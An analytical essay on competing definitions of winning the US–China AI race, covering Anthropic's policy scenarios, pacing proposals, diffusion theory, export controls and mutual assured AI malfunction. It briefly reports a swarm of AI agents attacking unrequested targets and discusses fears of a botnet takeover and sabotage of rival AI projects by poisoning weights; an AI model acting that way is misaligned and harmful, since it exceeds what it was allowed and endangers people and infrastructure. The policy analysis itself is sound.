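By a more modest criterion, an actor wins by staying far enough ahead in the most capable AI, for long enough, to write rules that others follow and to bargain from strength. It need not dominate its rivals, which keep their governments, armies and AI industries. In Gray's terms this is a strategic advantage, and its holder has to keep renewing it.

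Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out this view in detail. Anthropic treats the contest as a rivalry with no endpoint, in which either democracies or authoritarian regimes shape the rules and values of a world with AI.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. In the first of two scenarios it describes for that year, the US government has tightened its controls on advanced chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the gap growing. When an American lab makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and so strengthen the lead.

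In the second scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted them across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has adopted its own better models. Chinese military hackers have got further into American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI through their data centers in many countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

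Anthropic treats the second scenario as a failure even though the United States still has the best models, so the size of the lead matters too. Winning also depends on more than the models themselves. Anthropic lists four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them better.

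Anthropic recommends three sets of policies to bring about the first scenario. The United States would stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centers and buying chipmaking equipment through gaps in the rules. It would punish the unauthorized distillation of American models, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. And it would promote American AI abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, had already called access to chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The company reasons that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that AI models will increasingly help build their successors.

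The scenarios are better evidence of what Anthropic wants than of what would cause it. Nearly everything goes well in the scenario where the controls tighten, and nearly everything goes badly in the one where they don't. Anthropic doesn't describe a world in which the controls tighten and China catches up anyway, or one in which they loosen and the United States stays ahead.

### What the lead is for

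People who want such a lead want it mainly for security. Anthropic's best example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Even a lead of a few months was useful for security. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and it reports that the Firefox browser's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

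Anthropic also claims that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. It doesn't say exactly how, but presumably attacks would be more likely to fail and Beijing would fear a response it could not match. The company thinks a government could field a new targeting or drone-swarm capability within weeks of getting the model behind it. It also expects advanced AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would produce a lead in other military technologies.

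A second argument is that AI could make repression easier. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, which has limited what they can do, and AI could remove that need. Anthropic fears this for citizens of China and of other autocracies that buy Chinese systems. But an American lead would offer only partial protection, since Beijing could still use models a year or two old on its own population. The surveillance in Xinjiang that Anthropic cites already relies on facial recognition and biometric data. The lead would do more to limit Chinese exports of AI systems and delay Beijing's access to the newest tools.

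The third argument is about norms. Anthropic holds that the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone. Europe's AI law is a possible counterexample, because Europe does not lead in models. A defender could reply that developers decide how a model behaves before any regulator sees it. Anthropic adds that a company with a rival close behind will feel pressure to cut back on safety tests, and that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States is well ahead.

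### A lead as time to be spent

Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for using some of this time. He called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

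Amodei proposes to slow AI progress without halting training. The first step is to place outside evaluators inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems behave as intended, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

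Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei thinks the Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if those projects escaped the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

This changes the May paper's criterion, under which a longer lead is always better. In the September essay, a lead also gives the leader time to slow down, and a leader that never uses that time may reach dangerous systems first without knowing how to control them. The leader has to decide when to slow down as well as for how long, because the time is more useful at some points than at others. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers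 much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.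 But a delay at one company need not reduce the country's lead, because its American competitors can continue. Anthropic mostly risks falling behind them, which is one reason Amodei wants the companies to coordinate.

### What six months of safety might cost

Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead, meaning that its rival, at its usual pace, would need 12 months to reach the leader's present level. The leader stops improving its models for six months and works on safety. At its usual pace, the rival would end that period six months behind. But if the rival normally learns a great deal from the leader's new models, it might make only three months' progress without them. The leader would then be nine months ahead, having given up three months of its lead for six months of safety work.

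In general, if L is the lead at the start, s the number of months the leader spends, and g the months of progress the rival makes in each of them, then:

Remaining lead = L − g × s

In the example this is 12 − 0.5 × 6 = 9. The result depends heavily on g.

| Rival's gain per month (g) | Lead left after six months | Longest pause that keeps a six-month lead | Pause that uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
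| 0.5 | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |

In the first row, the leader could stop for one of Amodei's extra years and still be six months ahead, but a second year would use up the rest of its lead. In the second row, one year would use up the whole lead. A leader that slowed down without stopping would lose its lead more gradually.

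ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some support for a figure below 1. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. Chinese laboratories distill American models, buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies slow down, Chinese laboratories have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, while delaying the release of finished models might reduce the lead little or not at all. It acknowledges that the evidence on distillation is scarce.

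The third row represents a rival that speeds up when it sees its chance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. The article argues that Amodei assumes a rival of this kind, and objects that he asks the United States to slow down while also widening its lead. These requests are compatible if the controls he proposes reduce g. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express lists restrictions on chips, protection against model theft and action against distillation among his proposals, and each would reduce the rival's monthly progress. In the Leuven model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not have the same effect.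 The New Indian Express article criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

A leader might also regain the lead it has given up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China gives the US a greater advantage than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory, with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. At that rate, the leader in the example would regain its three-month lead in a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, and considers the cost of safety measures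 too small to matter by comparison.

These calculations assume that the rival can't steal the leader's work. If it stole the leader's model weights in the last week of the pause, a nine-month lead would shrink to almost nothing. Parrack calls a lead that others can steal "functionally illusory" and counts time to improve security as one of the main benefits of slowing down.

The leader in the example is no longer winning by the May paper's standard, because its nine-month lead is shorter than the 12 months that Anthropic treats as enough. It may be better off by the standard of the September essay if the safety work was worth more than three months of lead. Judging that requires knowing what the leader learned in those six months as well as how far ahead it still is.

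### Lead in what, by how much and for how long

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks talk of a lead is too vague to support the conclusions people draw from it. Like West, he points out that different countries can lead in different things, and he adds that an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He cares about specific differences in what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through software, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage regardless of whose models ranked higher.

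Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, by a contributor to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the related objection that the United States and China understand the contest differently. American companies have bet on computing power and very advanced AI. If China mostly wants something else, a lead in models may give the United States less leverage over it than Anthropic expects.

Anthropic names the contestants, the prize and a threshold, which are three of the five things that a claim to have won must specify. It says the most important capability is the intelligence of the models, and it sets the threshold at a lead of 12 to 24 months. But it does not explain why that is the right threshold, which surely depends on what the lead is for. Fixing a browser's security flaws took weeks, whereas Europe's AI law is still not fully in effect. The armed forces may need longer than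 Anthropic supposes. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American military can take over 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work, which would use up a one-year lead.

Anthropic is vaguest about duration. It wants democracies to be ahead in 2028 and throughout the transition to transformative AI, but it doesn't say when that transition ends or what would then make the lead unnecessary, so an actor could stay ahead every year and still not have won. Whether anyone can hold a lead for that long is also disputed.

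### How a rival would react

Bauschard warns that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. According to a 2025 report he cites from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort if they believed that American companies were close to AGI. A move against Taiwan could damage the lead directly, because the American advantage in chips depends partly on TSMC, which is based there.

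Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It considers a close race destabilizing, and expects a large lead to deter aggression and give Beijing a reason to cooperate. The two positions may apply to different periods. A rival that is still strong but expects to fall behind has more reason to act soon than one that is already far behind, which may have no good way to fight back. If so, the danger would be greatest while the United States was extending its lead from several months to two years, as Anthropic recommends.

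Neither side has much evidence about what Beijing would do. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to the September essay by accusing Amodei of trying to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That makes cooperation on American terms look less likely, though a newspaper's response is poor evidence of what China's leaders would risk.

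### The laboratory's own interest

Anthropic sells AI models, and its proposals would help it commercially. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its products, and export promotion enlarges its market. Graylin observes that the loudest believers in a decisive American lead are AI laboratories and their investors, who want light regulation and public money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei proposed how to pace the industry in his September essay, his company was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

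Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favor it. In its defense, the embedded evaluators would watch Anthropic too, and the six-week delay hurt the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing against its own interests and sometimes has not. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he also notes that Amodei admits a company can encourage good practice from second place, for instance when its safety policies attract recruits and competitors copy them. If that is right, wanting to improve the industry's norms is a weaker reason for racing ahead.

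Other parties to the argument also have interests. Chipmakers lose customers when the US government restricts sales to China, and Graylin, who opposes broad controls, spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses there. He nevertheless concedes that in a direct conflict some controls might provide time to adapt, coordinate with allies and strengthen defenses. Anthropic describes the purpose of a lead in similar terms, and Graylin has no obvious stake in Anthropic's success.

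## Winning as the widest use of AI

Anthropic treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as parts of the contest, but ranks both below the intelligence of the models. Many officials and scholars rank them above it. They think the winner is the side whose AI is used most, and that even the best model is worth little if few people use it.

This view has two versions. In one, a country wins by spreading AI, whoever built it, through its own economy, so that its factories, hospitals and offices become more productive than a rival's. In the other, a country wins when the rest of the world relies on AI that the country's own companies built. Governments often pursue both and seldom say which they would choose.

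### Use throughout one's own economy

The Cipher Brief's *America's Moonshot Moment in AI*, an opinion article, argues for adoption at home, saying the United States is in "an AI-adoption race, not an AI-infrastructure race". It proposes goals such as a million skilled manufacturing jobs within five years and average commutes 30 percent shorter within ten. These goals concern what AI does for people, and a country with the best models could still miss all of them.

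The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest argument for this version in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries, and make other technologies more productive. Ding argues that they change the balance between great powers mainly as they spread across whole economies, which takes decades. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology through its economy fastest gains a lasting advantage in productivity, even if another country invented it.

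The spread takes so long because each industry has to adapt the technology to its own work. Factories gained little from electric motors at first. The large gains came when engineers redesigned the buildings and gave each machine its own motor, instead of running them all from one shaft. Doing that in ten thousand factories takes a large number of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors. Ding therefore gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that increase the number of people who can apply a particular technology.

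In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the book with Ding and describe his historical cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes held lectures at night. As a result, machinery spread through many British industries, which Ding thinks mattered more than British dominance of any one of them.

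In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry, yet the United States overtook Britain. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which raised productivity across American manufacturing. American companies also applied basic chemical processes in many industries, while Germany's strength in chemistry did not make its whole economy the most productive.

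In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, including its service industries, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. By then, people trained through computer science degrees rather than evening lectures. Ding also compares computerization across more countries to check whether the pattern holds beyond great powers.

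### The rival account

Ding argues against the theory of leading sectors, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularize, according to a review of the book in an IMF magazine (2024). On this theory, a country rises by dominating the most important new industries early, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. Its companies earn near-monopoly profits, which pay for further innovation and for national power. A government that accepts the theory will concentrate on getting ahead in the key industry and keeping its secrets, much as Anthropic recommends for frontier models.

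The leading-sector theory can also explain much of Ding's evidence. A country that dominates a new industry has the experts, suppliers and income to spread the technology at home, so early leadership and wide use will often go together. Britain fits both theories, because it led in textiles and steam and spread machinery widely. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility but think the Japanese case distinguishes the theories, because Japan had the leading sectors and did not overtake the United States.

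Kang doubts that Japan could ever have overtaken the United States. By his figures, it had about a third as many people, so it would have needed three times the American output per person to match the American economy. He also blames Japanese governments for avoiding reform. Ding replies that Japan's total output reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, which made it a serious challenger, and that he measures power by size and efficiency together. Kang's arithmetic explains why Japan's economy stayed smaller, but not why Japan failed to overtake the United States in productivity, which is what Ding's theory is about. Still, the two countries differed in so many ways that this one case can't settle which theory is right.

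Applying his theory to AI, Ding judged the United States better placed than China because it had a broader supply of software engineers and its companies had adopted earlier computing technology more thoroughly. He complains that Washington is fixated on stopping advanced technology from leaking to China, and he regards turning away Chinese students as self-destructive, since they would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He plausibly argues that governments prefer to back leading sectors because companies in a favored industry know exactly what they stand to gain, while the benefits of wider training are spread across the economy.

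The most important doubt about Ding's argument is whether AI will spread the way electricity did. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. If an AI agent can study a company's records, write the software that connects it to them and train the staff, the shortage of engineers matters much less. The advantage might then go to whoever has the most capable agents, which would restore the case for seeking a lead in models. But an agent can't easily persuade a hospital to trust it or a regulator to approve it, so some of the delay would probably remain.

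Drezner also objects that the theory explains the past better than it helps with the present. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose, and if the effects take decades, power may already be shifting long before anyone can see it. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The delay is still a problem if the theory is used to decide who is winning. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and anyone relying on those statistics would have missed the American lead that Ding describes.

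### China's AI Plus targets

Governments that don't want to wait for the productivity figures can measure adoption instead. China's State Council set adoption targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called "AI Plus", published in August 2025. The plan aims to integrate AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It calls for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

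Much of the plan resembles what Ding would advise. It calls for AI education at every level, training for workers, and AI in every stage of production from design to operation. The 70 percent target is harder to assess because the plan applies it to devices and agents without saying what it is a percentage of. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reads it as the adoption of AI applications across the six fields. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, takes it to mean that over 70 percent of people in China will use such products daily. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian institute, notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration.

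The progress reported since then differs considerably depending on the reading. If the reading is about people, the nearest figure is the share of the population that uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like). Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) puts that share at 42.8 percent, or 602 million users, in December 2025. Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) puts it above 50 percent, with more than 700 million users, six months later. If the share kept rising by about seven points every six months, it would pass 70 percent around the end of 2027.

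China has much further to go in business adoption. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) cites an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent.

The target could be easy to meet for devices. The plan counts AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and household appliances as smart terminals, and a planning official expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, as reported in Global Times' *More than 30% of China's large industrial enterprises have adopted AI* (2026). Because people replace their phones every few years anyway, China could approach 70 percent by this measure without anyone changing how they work.

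None of these figures measures what Ding cares about. About three-quarters of China's generative AI users say they use it to get answers to questions, which may be useful but is a much smaller change than redesigning a factory. Seow, a historian of technology who also reviewed Ding's book, warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice and easily overstated, and asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. Officials who have to meet a target have a reason to choose the most generous definition.

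### Use by the rest of the world

American policy puts more emphasis on foreign customers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan states the link between size and standards as though it were obvious. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes and attacks the passage, arguing that politicians and lobbyists resist regulation by invoking a race that America must win.

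On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created a programme for selling complete AI systems, or "stacks", abroad. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips and data-center equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. They name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A foreign ministry can buy a whole system at once, and will presumably find it harder to replace than a single part.

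David Sacks defines winning this way when he says America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses its AI technology. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, gives the reasoning in more detail. It argues that the United States must compete on price and quantity as well as performance, because countries that fall behind will depend on foreign technology and be open to coercion. The consultancy wants few export controls, since buyers who can't get American products will turn to other suppliers or develop their own. It also expects whoever ends up with the largest ecosystem to have a significant presence in the Chinese market.

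This advice conflicts with Anthropic's. Every advanced chip that an American company sells to China raises the American share of the chip market but also helps Chinese laboratories build better models. A government that measures winning by market share will therefore tend to approve sales that a government measuring it by the lead in models would tend to refuse.

China pursues foreign users largely by giving models away. Users of an open-weight model pay for computing but usually not for the model. The State Council's plan describes AI as an "international public good", calls for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible, and promises to help countries of the Global South build their AI capabilities. It also calls for China to develop open-source projects and tools with international influence. In July 2026, the industry ministry claimed that China's open-source models had been downloaded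 more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Downloads are a poor count of users, because one company may download the same model many times, or download it and never use it.

American Global Strategies interprets the free models as an attempt to turn AI into a commodity, a product so cheap and standardized that buyers don't care who supplies it. It fears that within a few years Beijing will also be able to export a full stack of its own to developing countries and tie them to Chinese technical standards. The strategies differ because a commodity attracts customers easily but lets them switch suppliers, which a full stack is meant to make difficult.

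### How use could become power

A large market share is worth more to a state if customers can't easily leave, a condition economists call lock-in. People who treat market share as the test of victory have in mind several ways use might produce lock-in or some other lasting benefit. Most of these ways work much better for chips and cloud services than for models.

The simplest is the cost of switching. Suppose a company pays an American provider $1,000,000 a year for access to a model, and a Chinese open-weight model would do the same work for $600,000. Rewriting instructions, testing the new model and retraining staff would cost $200,000. The company would save $400,000 a year, so it would recover the cost in six months and would probably switch. If it also had to move its records to another cloud and rewrite its software for different chips, bringing the total cost to $2,000,000, it would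 need five years to recover the money and would probably stay.

American companies have shown how quickly businesses can switch AI models. According to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), American executives paid little attention to Chinese models before 2025, but Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash were using them by September 2026. China can lose this market as quickly as it entered it. Switching may become harder as AI agents build up a detailed record of how a business works, unless the business can take that record to another provider.

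Wide use can also lead to power through standards, which is the route the Action Plan emphasizes. But a standard helps its creator only if the creator keeps some control over it. OpenAI's format for sending requests to a model became so common that many competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, adopted it. Software written for OpenAI's models can therefore often run on a competitor's after a few changes to its settings, which makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave.

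A developer also has influence through a model's default behavior, such as how it answers questions about Taiwan. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it to change these defaults, but most users probably won't. This influence may be the most durable benefit China gets from its free models, because it doesn't depend on payment or a continuing connection. But it is hard to measure, and China has no obvious way to turn it into a concession on trade or security.

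A company that runs its model as an online service sees which tasks customers attempt and where the model fails, and may be able to use this to improve the next version. RAND includes this kind of feedback in its account of how an early lead grows. A business that runs open weights on its own servers sends nothing back to the developer. Chinese companies that give away their models therefore lose much of this information, except from customers who use the versions hosted by the companies themselves.

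They also give up revenue. The Free Press estimates American spending on AI data centers, chips and computing power at roughly $700 billion in 2026 and calls it a bet that today's models will earn enough to pay for the next ones. If a customer replaces a million-dollar American service with an open-weight model, the American company loses a million dollars and the Chinese developer may gain nothing. It can be sensible for China to want this, but the benefit is the damage to a competitor's income. China's income from the strategy depends on selling something else, such as cloud services or devices.

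The remaining way to use market share is to threaten to cut off the product. American companies can close a foreign customer's account, and Washington can stop the sale of chips. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has already copied. Beijing could withhold later versions, which would hurt the customer more as the old one became outdated, but the customer could then switch to another developer's model. A threat over chips is stronger because few companies make advanced ones, but it also gives buyers who take it seriously a reason to avoid American suppliers.

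Sacks's test is weak because "American AI technology" covers products that give very different amounts of power. A Brazilian bank might run Alibaba's Qwen model on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data center. China supplies the model, but American companies receive most of the money, and Washington could do more than Beijing to interrupt the service. If 80 percent of the world's users did the same, China would win by a count of models and the United States by a count of chips. The American win would be worth more, at least until China could offer competitive chips too.

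### One country at home, another abroad

For adoption at home, a reasonable criterion would be that AI raises output per hour of work by more than it does in the rival's economy, across most industries and over about ten years. Economists would have to separate AI's effect from everything else that affected productivity in those years, which is difficult. They would also have to account for a country's size. As Kang notes, Switzerland would be a great power if output per person were enough. A small country could lead in productive use of AI without changing the balance between the United States and China.

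A criterion based on use abroad should specify which layer of the AI stack it covers and test whether customers could leave. One such criterion is supplying more than half of the world's AI computing for ten years, to customers who would need several years to replace it. A lead in downloads, or in users who could switch next month, would show popularity but not a secure position.

A country can meet one of these criteria without the other because they require different strengths. Selling abroad requires products that foreigners want at a price they can afford. Using AI well at home requires skilled workers and managers willing to reorganize, but the product can come from abroad. In the 1980s, Japanese companies sold consumer electronics around the world, while American businesses, according to Ding, benefited more from using computers.

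The same installation can count for both sides. When DoorDash runs a Chinese open-weight model, it adds to China's share of the world's AI use. If the model makes DoorDash more productive, it also adds to AI adoption in the United States. An American official who cares about market share would regard this as a loss, while one who accepts Ding's theory could regard it as low-cost help from a competitor.

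## Denial, deterrence and rivalry without a final winner

A government can judge its success by what its rival fails to gain, as well as by its own lead in models or large share of the world's users. Some Americans would be satisfied if China did not win, and others if nobody could win. Still others expect the rivalry to go on indefinitely and want only for their country to stay safe and prosperous while it does.

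### What chip controls would have to achieve

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls are the clearest case of denial in the contest over AI. They do not directly add to American capability, and they cost American chipmakers some sales, so their value depends on what they prevent.

The strictest test of success is that China never obtains a given capability. A weaker test is that China obtains it later than it otherwise would have. The weakest is that China obtains it at about the same time but pays more, and so has less to spend on other things.

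Most advocates of denial claim that it delays a rival. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how members of the administration came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. They concluded that America had to stop China from building it first, and in practice they tried to slow China down by limiting its access to chips. Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead also amounts to a delay.

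Stopping China from reaching an AI capability first is a much more modest goal than stopping it from ever reaching it. If whoever gets there first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a delay of a few months could deny China victory permanently. Otherwise, the value of a delay depends entirely on how the leader uses the time, and the controls must keep extending the delay.

The delay caused by controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe when China would have reached a given capability without them. Graylin argues that the controls are failing, since the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening them. Suppose an American laboratory reaches some capability in January and a Chinese one reaches it in April. The gap is three months whether the controls delayed the Chinese laboratory by two months or not at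 all. Graylin's figures are therefore evidence against the claim that controls can keep China a year or more behind, but they don't show that controls have had no effect.

There is better evidence that the controls raise Chinese companies' costs. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, discussed the chip gap in a podcast interview with Christopher Chivvis, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). He said the best Chinese-made chips were 60 to 70 percent as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022. If that describes their speed, a Chinese company would need roughly 143,000 to 167,000 of them to match 100,000 of the Nvidia chips, plus extra electricity and networking. Some of this disadvantage would exist without the controls, since China's chip industry started well behind.

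Higher costs may also make it harder to delay China later, because they give it a reason to develop its own chips. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) consider chip controls essentially useless if China develops a workable alternative to American computing hardware. They think controls could still delay China if it catches up mainly through distillation, theft or the spread of new methods.

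Washington has not settled on one of these aims. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions again, including on foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on American ones later.

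### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Export controls hold back one side while leaving the other free to win. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation in which neither side could win, because a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

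The argument starts from the position of a state that has fallen behind. That state will be at the leader's mercy if the leader builds a superintelligence and controls it, and may perish with everyone else if the leader loses control of it. The follower therefore has a strong reason to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would have the means to do so.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions against a rival's AI project. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers may then secretly damage the training data or the model's weights so that the finished system performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Next come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the building, and finally threats to assets unrelated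 to AI.

A state can expect to lose its AI project to sabotage if any capable rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. According to the paper, the most dangerous kind of project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if they made overall progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into one year. A data center that only runs chatbots for the public should not provoke an attack.

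For this to work, each side must see enough of the other's work to tell a recursion from a chatbot service. Each must also know that the other is ready to sabotage a dangerous project, and must recognize sabotage when it happens, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Spying would supply some of this information. The paper also proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could examine a laboratory's code and report only whether it was keeping to the agreed limits.

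Under the proposal, both sides would remain vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1972 when they limited defenses against ballistic missiles. States would agree not to fortify their data centers and would build them far from cities. The standoff, which isn't supposed to last for decades, is meant to give states that want more capable AI a reason to accept inspections, which would let them proceed with less risk of attack.

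### Objections to MAIM

One criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy* is that MAIM would be unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that it would stop some important advances, and warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already argued that fortification is impractical. Putting a huge data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

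That answer is good for bunkers but weaker for hacking. The same paper recommends better security to keep model weights away from terrorists, and Anthropic wants to keep them from China too. Stopping terrorists presumably takes much less security than stopping a major intelligence agency, so the two recommendations can coexist for now. But every improvement in a laboratory's security also removes some ways to sabotage it without bombs.

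MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what the offender stands to lose. A government that starts a nuclear war may lose its country, whereas one whose training run is sabotaged may lose only a few months. Suppose a project is a year from completion and each successful act of sabotage delays it by four months. Its owner might well carry on and hope the next attempt fails, so the rival would have to keep succeeding. "Superintelligence Strategy" answers that the rival can escalate, even to threats against non-AI assets. Such threats are more frightening but also less believable, because the rival would be risking a war.

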